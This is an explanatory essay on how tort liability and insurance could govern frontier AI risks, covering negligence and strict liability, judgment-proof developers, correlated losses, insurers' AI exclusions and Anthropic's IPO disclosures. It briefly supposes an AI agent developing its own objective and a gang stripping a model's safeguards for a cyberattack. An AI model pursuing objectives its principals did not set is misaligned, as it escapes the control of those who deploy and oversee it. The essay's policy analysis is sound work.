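# Insurance and Liability Design for Advanced AI Risks

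## How liability and insurance are meant to control risk

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Insurance is a contract under which a company agrees to cover an uncertain loss in return for a fixed payment. Together they determine who pays for most accidents, from car crashes to oil spills, and a growing number of lawyers and economists want to apply both to advanced AI. Their proposals mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The idea is that a developer that expects to pay for the damage its systems cause has a reason to prevent it. This works less well when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

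The relevant law is mostly tort law, which lets people sue whoever injured them, even without a contract. It can apply to a new technology without a new statute. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls American regulation of AI development before harm occurs "anemic" and expects tort law to do most of the governing until that changes.

### Liability as a price on harm

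Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory. *Economic Analysis of Law* (Shavell, 2000) gives an example in which a $500 precaution lowers the harm for which a firm would be liable from $3,000 to $2,000. The firm takes the precaution because it saves $1,000 by spending $500. If the precaution cost $1,500, the firm would choose to pay for the harm instead. On the economic view, that would be the right choice, because the precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented.

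Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Liability is supposed to make the firm want to minimize the same total.

The two main liability rules are strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that in a simple model both rules lead firms to take the best level of care. A strictly liable firm bears the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*, so it minimises that total. Under negligence, a firm can avoid damages by meeting the court's standard of care, and if the court has set the standard correctly, meeting it is the firm's cheapest option.

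Strict liability and negligence are no longer equivalent once the model is less simple. A court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm, but a court applying negligence must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the firm took. This is difficult when the risks are novel and poorly understood, as Ramakrishnan says those of frontier AI are.

The rules also differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, so liability gives the driver no reason to drive fewer miles. Shavell's 2005 survey, *Liability for Accidents*, extends this point to anything a court cannot easily observe and include in its standard of care, and his shorter 2008 entry of the same name gives research and development as an example. For a frontier developer, such factors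 could include how many models it trains and how much safety research it funds.

Courts nonetheless use negligence for most accidents. They generally keep strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting with explosives. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that this restriction is an error. Strict liability also applies to sellers of defective products, and employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Either doctrine might one day cover AI systems, but Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now.

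Whichever rule applies, a claimant has to show causation. If people near a polluting factory get cancer, the factory owes damages only for the cancers its pollution caused. The harm must usually also have been foreseeable, meaning roughly that a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have anticipated harm of that sort. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report written partly by employees of an insurance group, includes foreseeability in its definitions of negligence, products liability and liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

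These requirements exclude some AI harms from liability. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) imagines a developer whose published model details help competitors catch up, pushing the leading companies to hurry and take less care. No court could sensibly trace a later accident back to the publication. Weil also doubts that AI-generated election misinformation would give anyone a legal claim. He concedes these limits despite strongly supporting liability for AI.

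A successful claimant receives compensatory damages, which match the loss. A court may add punitive damages beyond that loss to punish or deter. The economic argument for adding them is that injurers sometimes escape liability. If a polluter does $10,000 of harm per episode and the authorities catch it one time in three, the penalty should be $30,000 each time it is caught, so that it pays an average of $10,000 per episode. In general, if an injurer causes harm *h* and is held liable with probability *q*, the penalty should be *h/q*, though the injurer cannot pay more than it owns.

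Shavell estimates that the legal and other costs of liability come to more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, and that ordinary medical or property insurance would compensate people more cheaply. He concludes that liability must be justified by the accidents it prevents. Many lawyers would object that tort law exists to do justice between the injurer and the injured. Ramakrishnan sympathizes with that view but suggests that, for risks like a biological catastrophe, preventing the harm plausibly matters far more than fairness between two litigants. If he is right, a rule for catastrophic AI risk that pays some victims but does not change how developers behave has mostly failed.

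### What an insurer takes on

An insured company pays a premium. When it has a loss, it pays the first part, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. If the deductible is $1 million, the limit is $50 million on top of that, and the company owes $80 million in damages, the insurer pays $50 million and the company pays the other $30 million.

An insurance policy can cover an AI company's own losses, such as a fire in its data centre, or its liability to other people. A company that buys too little cover for its own buildings bears the loss itself, but if it buys too little liability cover, the people who go unpaid may be strangers who had no say in the policy.

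Insurers can sell such contracts because pooling makes independent losses more predictable. If 10,000 policyholders each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, the insurer should expect about 100 claims, or $10 million. In roughly nineteen years out of twenty, the number of claims will fall between 80 and 120, so the insurer can charge each policyholder a little over $1,000. Pooling does not average out correlated losses. If a single cause with a 1% chance of occurring each year struck all the policyholders together, the average yearly loss would still be $10 million, but the insurer would have a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

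Insurers can buy insurance from other insurers, called reinsurance, to spread the losses from a Florida hurricane across companies all over the world. Reinsurance works less well when one cause produces losses in many places at once. Weil and colleagues point out that if only a few developers supply the models behind many applications, one model's failure could affect many of those applications together.

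Adverse selection and moral hazard cause further difficulties. Adverse selection arises when buyers know their own risk better than the insurer does. The riskiest buyers are the most eager for cover, the insurer raises its price to match, and the safer ones leave. A frontier developer will normally know more about its unreleased models than any underwriter. Moral hazard arises because policyholders have less incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers' defences include deductibles, premiums that vary with each policyholder's risk, inspections, and conditions that the policyholder must meet to be paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that these defences can sometimes make an insured industry safer than an uninsured one, which would make insurers a kind of private regulator. Trout presents this claim as contested, and he works at the Artificial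 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

### The judgment-proof problem

So far we have assumed that the injurer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines what happens when the injurer cannot. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is all he has to lose. A person or firm that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, and is not fully deterred by them.

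Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is under strict liability and has no insurance. Its systems have a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A precaution costing $0.5 billion a year would halve that chance.

| Billions of dollars a year | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss with the precaution | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Saving | 1.0 | 0.1 |
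| Cost of the precaution | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The precaution would leave society $0.5 billion better off, but the developer would spend $0.5 billion to save itself $0.1 billion, so it does not buy the precaution. This happens even though everyone knows the odds, nobody is malicious, and the courts work perfectly. Punitive damages would not help, because the first $20 billion of the judgment already takes everything the developer has.

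The same gap distorts the decision whether to enter the business. If a product earns this developer $0.3 billion a year and carries an expected penalty of $0.2 billion, it looks worth launching, even though its expected harm is $2 billion.

Under strict liability, the developer would need assets of $100 billion before it chose the precaution, because halving a 1% chance of ruin saves it only half a percent of its assets each year. Under negligence, $50 billion is enough, because buying the precaution removes the liability entirely and saves a full 1%, assuming the courts treat the precaution as reasonable care. Shavell therefore thinks the problem is milder under negligence, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI developers close to insolvency for similar reasons.

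This result depends on Shavell's choice to model care as effort, which does not reduce the injurer's wealth. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper with a similar title, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. In the example, deducting the $0.5 billion spent on care from the developer's wealth lowers the wealth needed for strict liability to work only slightly, from $100 billion to $99.5 billion. Neither rule would lead a developer with $20 billion to take the precaution. For a richer developer, the same problem arises at a larger loss, so whether today's companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss being considered.

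The developer has little reason to insure itself. A fair premium for full cover would be $2 billion a year (1% of $200 billion), and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average returns never buys such a policy, and even a cautious firm declines if its assets are low enough.

The law could require the developer to buy insurance. If the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution, taking it lowers the fair premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the developer will spend $0.5 billion on the precaution. If the insurer cannot see it, the premium stays the same either way, and the developer loses even the $0.1 billion incentive it had without insurance. Shavell (2005) reaches the same two conclusions in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Much of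 the debate over AI insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how much care an AI company takes.

Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. Minimum asset requirements keep out some firms that could have paid for the expected harm, though not the worst case. Extending liability to parent companies helps only if they have their own money at stake and can control what the injurer does. Safety regulation can work even when firms have few assets, but it is limited by what the regulator knows, and a firm that complies still pays nothing for the remaining risk. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money left to lose, but they place a heavy burden on society.

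### Four sizes of loss

The compulsory-insurance example assumed that an insurer could pay $200 billion, which may not be true. The most useful way to sort AI losses is by whether anyone could pay for them. The boundaries between size categories depend on the wealth of developers and insurers, so fixed dollar amounts would be misleading.

Routine losses are those that a developer or its ordinary insurer can pay without strain. In financial terms, they include the lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users' suicides, terrible as the facts are. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five of these suits. Because the money is available, the design problem is mostly legal: who was at fault, how a family can prove it without ruinous expense, and which insurance policy covers the loss.

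A loss is catastrophic but insurable when it could bankrupt the company that caused it, or a single insurer, while many insurers and reinsurers together could still pay. Because the company may be unable to pay the damages it owes (the judgment-proof problem), someone has to secure the money before the accident and price a risk with few past losses to go by. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from a classic list of conditions for an insurable risk, including that losses occur at random and that the largest possible loss has a limit. A catastrophic risk can meet those conditions, but does not always.

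Some losses would be too large for private companies to cover. Weil and colleagues suggest that damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for example from the failure of an AI system running critical infrastructure, may push the limits of what anyone can insure. Losses above that limit fall on the state or the victims. Whoever designs the system has to decide openly which of them will bear these losses, and find a way to charge developers for a risk that no premium fully covers. Weil suggests awarding punitive damages after near misses, which are events that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophes.

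An existential loss, such as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, would leave no court to award compensation and perhaps nobody to sue, so any incentive has to act beforehand. Weil concedes that his proposal fails for dangers that give no warning shot, because there would be no near miss to punish. Liability and insurance have very little to offer against those dangers, which have to be controlled by regulation or avoided by not building the system.

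Two possible developments, recursive self-improvement and transformative AI, would disrupt the use of liability and insurance to control risk. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop more capable AI systems with less and less human labour. If this happened quickly, a model could go from a routine risk to a catastrophic one within a single policy term. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Vast numbers of people could lose their livelihoods because of it without anyone having committed a tort.

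## Which AI losses can be insured, and what insurers cover now

An insurer can sell cover only for losses that it can roughly predict and afford to pay. Baruch Berliner's *Large Risks and Limits of Insurability* (1985) set out nine conditions for judging whether a risk qualifies, and the industry still applies them to unfamiliar risks. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state regulators, uses a similar but shorter list: many similar policyholders, accidental and measurable losses, a calculable chance of loss, an affordable premium, and no single event that hits most policyholders together.

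### Testing AI against the conditions

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund. According to that assessment, generative AI fails three of Berliner's conditions outright and has difficulty meeting most of the others. The table marks those three as failures, and its ratings for the rest are rougher.

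| Berliner's condition | What the insurer needs | How AI losses fare |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, outside the policyholder's control | Mostly met, though a developer chooses how much to test a model and when to release it |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer can survive | Fails |
| Average loss | A typical loss of moderate size | Met for most errors by chatbots and office software |
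| Loss frequency | Enough past losses to estimate the odds | Fails |
| Information | A clear view of each policyholder's risk | Fails |
| Premium | A price that covers claims and that buyers will pay | Uncertain, because insurers charge more for risks they cannot estimate |
| Policy limits | Limits high enough to be worth buying | Met for many businesses that use AI, but not for the largest developers |
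| Public policy | Cover that does not encourage harmful conduct | Depends on whether insurers can control moral hazard |
| Law | Rules that permit the cover and stay fairly stable | Strained, since courts have decided few AI cases |

Insurers can still cover part of an unbounded loss, even though it fails the condition on maximum loss, by setting a policy limit. The developer pays for losses above that limit until its money runs out, and the victims bear the rest. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of an AI loss insurers can cover than whether they can cover it.

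Loss frequency is hard to estimate because the record is short and the losses keep changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) traces the worst incidents from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, and his many co-authors do not all endorse every claim.) According to figures from Testudo, another AI insurer, cited by CSIS, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. A cumulative count can only rise, and this one started very low, but the growth suggests why an insurer would hesitate to price next year's policies from the claims of three years ago.

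CSIS considers the information problem the most basic of the three. Insurers often cannot tell which models a business runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Trout and colleagues make a similar point by comparing two surveys. Nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison fits the worry that underwriters are guessing, but it is loose, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and the businesses surveyed were not necessarily Lloyd's customers.

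### Why shared models defeat pooling

Insurers can check most of Berliner's conditions one policyholder at a time, but the regulators' condition about single events applies to the whole pool. AI risks could fail to meet that condition even if every policy looked sound.

Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies, and each policyholder's yearly loss has a standard deviation of *σ*, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two policyholders' losses. It is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total loss is *nσ²* from the policies themselves, plus *ρσ²* for each of the *n(n−1)* ordered pairs of policies. Dividing by *n²* and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy:

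*σ√((1−ρ)/n + ρ)*

As the insurer adds policies, the first term under the root shrinks towards zero, but the second term stays where it is.

| Number of policies | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0 | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32*σ* | 0.53*σ* |
| 100 | 0.10*σ* | 0.46*σ* |
| 1,000 | 0.03*σ* | 0.45*σ* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001*σ* | 0.45*σ* |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand policies are about as unpredictable as five independent ones, and selling another 999,000 hardly helps.

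Correlation between losses raises the premium, even when each business's own risk stays the same. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million whether or not the losses are correlated, but the standard deviation of its total bill is about $31 million if they are independent and about $446 million if *ρ* is 0.2. If the insurer holds capital equal to two standard deviations, and its investors want 10% a year on that capital, the premium before expenses is about $106,000 per business in the independent case and $189,000 in the correlated one.

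AI losses could become correlated in this way because, as Weil and colleagues warned, many applications run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. If an insurer's customers divide evenly among the three, and 60% of the variance in each customer's losses comes from its provider's model, then losses have a correlation of 0.6 between two customers of the same provider and zero between customers of different providers. About a third of all pairs share a provider, so the average correlation is about 0.2.

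The true correlation may be much lower, because businesses use the same model in different ways and with different safeguards, and a provider can sometimes withdraw a faulty update before it does much damage. But even a correlation of 0.01 would make 1,000 policies only as predictable as 91 independent ones. CSIS doubts that any insurer has priced this risk credibly yet, and compares it to terrorism and pandemics.

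Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover far more AI risk than they do now, but recommend that, for the time being, they exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. This exclusion protects insurers, but a business that cannot claim on its own policy has more reason to sue the developer. If thousands of businesses sue, their modest losses add up to an enormous liability for one company.

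Pooling frontier developers would not help much either, because there are only a handful of them. Even if five of them had wholly independent accidents, the standard deviation of their average loss would still be 0.45*σ*. An insurer that covers them needs a lot of capital to back a small number of policies.

### How much insurers could pay

Trout estimated in 2025 that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover on the commercial market. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, together hold about $1.1 trillion more in assets than they expect to owe. The most one company can buy is less than 2% of this surplus.

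The gap exists because the surplus already backs every house, car, factory and hospital that those insurers cover. An insurer that committed a large part of it to one AI developer would put its other customers' protection at risk. Regulators also limit such risks. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which means failing no more than about once in 200 years. This forces insurers to plan for rare disasters, but an AI catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year could be too rare for the test to cover.

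An accident that did $100 billion of direct damage would exceed what Trout thinks a single company could insure by a factor of five, and would equal about 9% of the American surplus. If the damage fell on many people who had insured their own property, the industry might absorb much of it. If all the money had to come through the developer's liability policy, most of it would not be available. In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, the damage sets off a slump that costs several trillion dollars, and frightened insurers make the slump worse by withdrawing cover. That outcome requires several things to go wrong in turn, and AIUC has a commercial interest in the warning, but insurers did withdraw terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

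### Could developers pay for themselves?

Trout found little evidence in 2025 that the major AI developers were judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and they have become much richer since. Late that year, Semafor reported that Anthropic had raised a total of $32 billion from investors and OpenAI $60 billion. A $20 billion judgment would have equaled more than 60% of Anthropic's total.

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for the previous three months was $16.96 billion. In November it went public at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of that went to existing shareholders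 selling their own stock. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion out of cash and have more than $110 billion left.

A larger judgment is harder to assess, because deterrence and compensation depend on different kinds of wealth. Deterrence depends on how much the owners stand to lose, including the value of their shares. The $20 billion developer in the earlier example refused to spend $0.5 billion a year to halve a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. A developer worth $1.1 trillion would buy the precaution, since it would save $1 billion a year in expected damages. Its incentives fail only at a higher level of harm. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, halving the chance is worth $50 billion a year to society but at most $5.5 billion to the shareholders.

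An AI company with a high stock-market valuation may still be unable to pay accident victims. An accident that led to a $200 billion judgment would probably sharply lower the share price and deter lenders, making it hard for the company to raise the money. Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has also committed about $895.4 billion to buying and leasing computing power and other infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. In a bankruptcy, accident victims might have to share the remaining assets with cloud providers and bondholders.

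The richest developers therefore no longer need insurance to pay a $20 billion claim. Insurance could still help victims, because an insurer has to keep reserves, while a developer can spend its cash on chips before an accident. Smaller developers may be worth far less than $20 billion, so they may still need insurance to pay such a claim.

### What existing policies cover

Most of the AI cover now in force is silent cover, meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers wrote much of this cover before they had thought about AI and have not charged for the extra risk.

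Which policy pays depends on the harm. Trout describes three policies that frontier developers typically hold. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a developer's coding agent negligently introduced a bug into a client's software. Commercial general liability insurance might pay if a machine with the developer's model built in injured someone. A cyber policy might occasionally pay if an agent opened a security hole or made a data breach worse. In each case the insurer can argue that the policy was never meant to cover AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Brokers told researchers they expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far.

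Trout considers it almost certain that developers' policies exclude three sources of catastrophic loss: warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a hostile government used a model to shut down a power grid, the insurer could invoke both the war and infrastructure exclusions. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single error. In Trout's example, a breach affecting 100,000 customers leads to 50 lawsuits against a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim. The insurer owes $5 million in total because all the lawsuits stem from one event.

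Insurers are much keener to cover the buildings that house AI. Hindustan Times quotes Aon calling data centres the insurance market's "biggest ever opportunity." A data centre has a known value and location. If it burns down, the insurer's loss is limited to the cost of the building, its equipment and the interrupted business, whereas a developer's liability to third parties has no natural limit.

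### The spread of exclusions

Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard policy forms used by much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. By the middle of that year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

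These numbers overstate how far insurers have retreated. They average about 48 filings per state, and an insurer that files the same wording in every state can add dozens to the total. Filing an exclusion also doesn't oblige an insurer to use it. The insurer AIG told the Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited. It advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data loss or professional services, that an insurer could stretch to deny an AI claim.

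How much cover an exclusion removes will depend on its wording. An exclusion of claims "for" AI-generated content is fairly narrow, but an exclusion of any claim "arising out of" AI output might apply even when AI played only an incidental part. If a nurse gave the wrong dose after reading a summary that happened to come from a chatbot, the insurer might argue that the broader exclusion applied.

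Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 to object to AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, called them a "backward step" that would create uncertainty and disputes, and warned that Marsh would advise clients to take their business elsewhere. Marsh earns money by finding cover for insurance buyers, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions. But it also conceded in the letter that AI agents and autonomous decisions create some new exposures, and that brokers and insurers will have to work out together how to handle them.

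Both sides have the history of cyber insurance in mind. Insurers first covered hacking under general policies that didn't mention it, then excluded it, and eventually sold separate policies for it. If AI insurance follows the same path, a market in dedicated AI policies will follow today's exclusions. But CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. A gap in AI cover would matter much more if AI systems became dangerous before it closed.

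### The specialist insurers

A small market for explicit AI cover already exists. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. AIUC, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, has backing from the Lloyd's market, and Testudo, a British company, is affiliated with Lloyd's. CSIS lists Armilla AI alongside them as an early specialist.

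CSIS finds that limits across this market reach at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. That may be enough for a company whose customer-service bot misquotes a price. A frontier developer would need 400 policies of Munich Re's maximum size to reach the $20 billion that Trout regards as the ceiling for commercial insurance, and all of them would depend on the same models.

The biggest AI companies seem to want more cover than insurers offer. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Journal that these companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." He would like to sell them that cover, so his account of demand should be treated with some caution, but the limits insurers advertise support his account of supply. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the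 billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data, standards and disaster models. They expect society-scale catastrophes to require other institutions, possibly including a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

An AI insurance policy may still exclude the losses a buyer fears most. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, which could help little when an agent does something nobody planned. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which, read strictly, would rule out most of what frontier developers make. One policy defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives," so an insurer might dispute a claim over an agent that had developed its own objective.

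Even a small policy has some benefit, because the insurer has to examine the system before selling it. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often price AI policies by simulating how often the system makes mistakes, which amounts to an informal audit. These tests measure ordinary errors much better than rare disasters.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to their business, and Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. In passages quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic acknowledges that its present cover may not be enough for harm from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour. It tells investors that neither any single insurer nor "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident.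 It adds that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave any risk out. Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 94 pages (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The passage is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic has tried to buy this cover and its account matches what brokers and specialist insurers report.

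Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors that it copied their books to train its models. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the whole sum, that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising, and that the company has given some parties uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses without limit. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that the company had paid $300 million by the end of 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion in June 2026, with other copyright suits pending. The settlement was 30 times the size of Munich Re's largest AI policy but only about 1% of the cash Anthropic held, so Anthropic could afford a loss far too big for the AI insurance market.

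OpenAI bought some insurance for new AI risks through Aon, according to Semafor. People familiar with the policy disagree about how much it covers, and the highest figure is $300 million.

### Why no policy can pay for extinction

Anthropic also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its IPO filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A bigger insurance industry could pay for more catastrophes, but no amount of capital would let it insure against human extinction.

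Insurance moves money from people who have escaped a loss to people who have suffered one. After a hurricane in Florida, premiums from elsewhere can pay for builders, timber and hospital beds, because most of the world still has those things to sell. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to receive a payment. Even if insurers paid every claim after a disaster that destroyed most of the world's economy, the survivors would find very little food or medicine for sale.

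Insurance premiums would not reflect the risk of human extinction either. An insurer sets premiums according to the claims it expects to pay, and it would never pay a claim for extinction. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and one also has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. A purely commercial insurer would charge both the same $100 million, plus its margin. thezvi similarly observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

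An insurer might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, by requiring better security or monitoring to prevent a $10 billion accident. But it would pay for these measures only as far as they saved it money on claims, so it would offer no discount for a precaution that prevented only extinction.

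## Negligence, strict liability and liability channelled to the developer

A liability insurer pays only when its policyholder is legally liable, so how much insurance money reaches victims of an AI disaster depends first on tort law. American courts would judge most such cases under negligence. Several scholars prefer strict liability, and one proposal would also make the developer the only party that victims could sue.

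### How a court would treat a large AI harm today

Suppose a criminal gang strips the safeguards from a frontier model and uses it to disable hospital computers in thirty states. Patients die, the attack ruins expensive equipment, and thousands of the hospitals' suppliers lose income. The victims sue the developer.

Claimants first have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND Corporation primer (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. This duty covers AI developers by default, so the patients' families and the hospitals would probably meet the requirement, but many of the suppliers would not. The primer notes that negligence law protects people from purely financial loss or emotional distress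 only in narrow circumstances. Lost income could be much of the total harm in a large cyberattack, so even a plainly careless developer might owe damages for only part of it.

The next element is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts give a lot of weight to what the rest of the industry does. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, watch for suspicious use and prevent theft of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a developer that does none of this will look negligent. The RAND primer points out that safety-minded companies can therefore raise the legal standard for their rivals by publicising good practices. But industry practice isn't conclusive. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for putting to sea without working radios, even though most of the industry did the same.

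The claimants' harder problem may be naming a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil makes this point in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and adds that not building the system does not count as one. If nobody yet knows how to make a kind of system safe, a developer could build it, take every known precaution, cause a disaster and owe nothing. Claimants also need evidence, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish who should be liable.

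The claimants must then show that the careless act caused the harm. The developer might argue that the gang could have used another company's model just as easily, so its own carelessness made no difference. It will also argue that the gang, which committed the crime, is the proximate cause, the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. Most American courts reject that defence if the developer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. According to the RAND primer, however, some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others sometimes excuse the defendant even when it was. Developers have often warned that criminals might misuse their models, which helps claimants show that the misuse was foreseeable, though the novelty of the risk favours the developers. According to the primer, states could plausibly split over AI as they have over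 guns.

With victims in thirty states, the developer could face suits under many bodies of law, before juries with no technical training, and might settle even a case it expected to win. The authors conclude that careless developers face considerable liability, possibly enough to bankrupt them. The uncertainty also makes the risk hard for insurers to price.

### The case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers strict liability easier to apply than negligence because courts would not have to judge how much care was reasonable in such a technical field. He was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worried that strict liability would hold back innovation and saw tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators arrived.

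Ramakrishnan has since proposed a way for negligence law to handle some of this difficulty. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, he would let the jury infer from that fact alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow similar inferences for accidents that rarely happen without negligence. This would help the families in the chatbot suits a great deal, but it would help the hospital patients less, because a hacking tool that obeys a hacker may not have malfunctioned in any obvious sense.

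The second argument is that strict liability gives developers more reason to fund safety research. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million a year looking for a better way to control its models, and finding one would cut the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $400 million. A strictly liable developer that can pay its damages would fund the research, because it would save $600 million a year in expected damages. Under negligence it might save nothing. No court will blame it for failing to use a technique that nobody has invented, and once the technique exists, the court may expect the developer to use it. Weil considers this a decisive advantage of strict liability, because he thinks the safety of frontier AI depends on techniques that do not exist yet.

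In an economic model by Chen et al., liability can lead to an efficient amount of research that makes AI safer in general, but no liability rule does so for research aimed specifically at extreme risks, where regulation can do better. Liability probably falls short there because a developer gains little from preventing a disaster for which it could never pay in full.

Shavell's point about activity levels applies here too. A developer might take reasonable care with each AI agent but run a million of them inside the company, and only strict liability would make it pay for the risk that the extra agents add.

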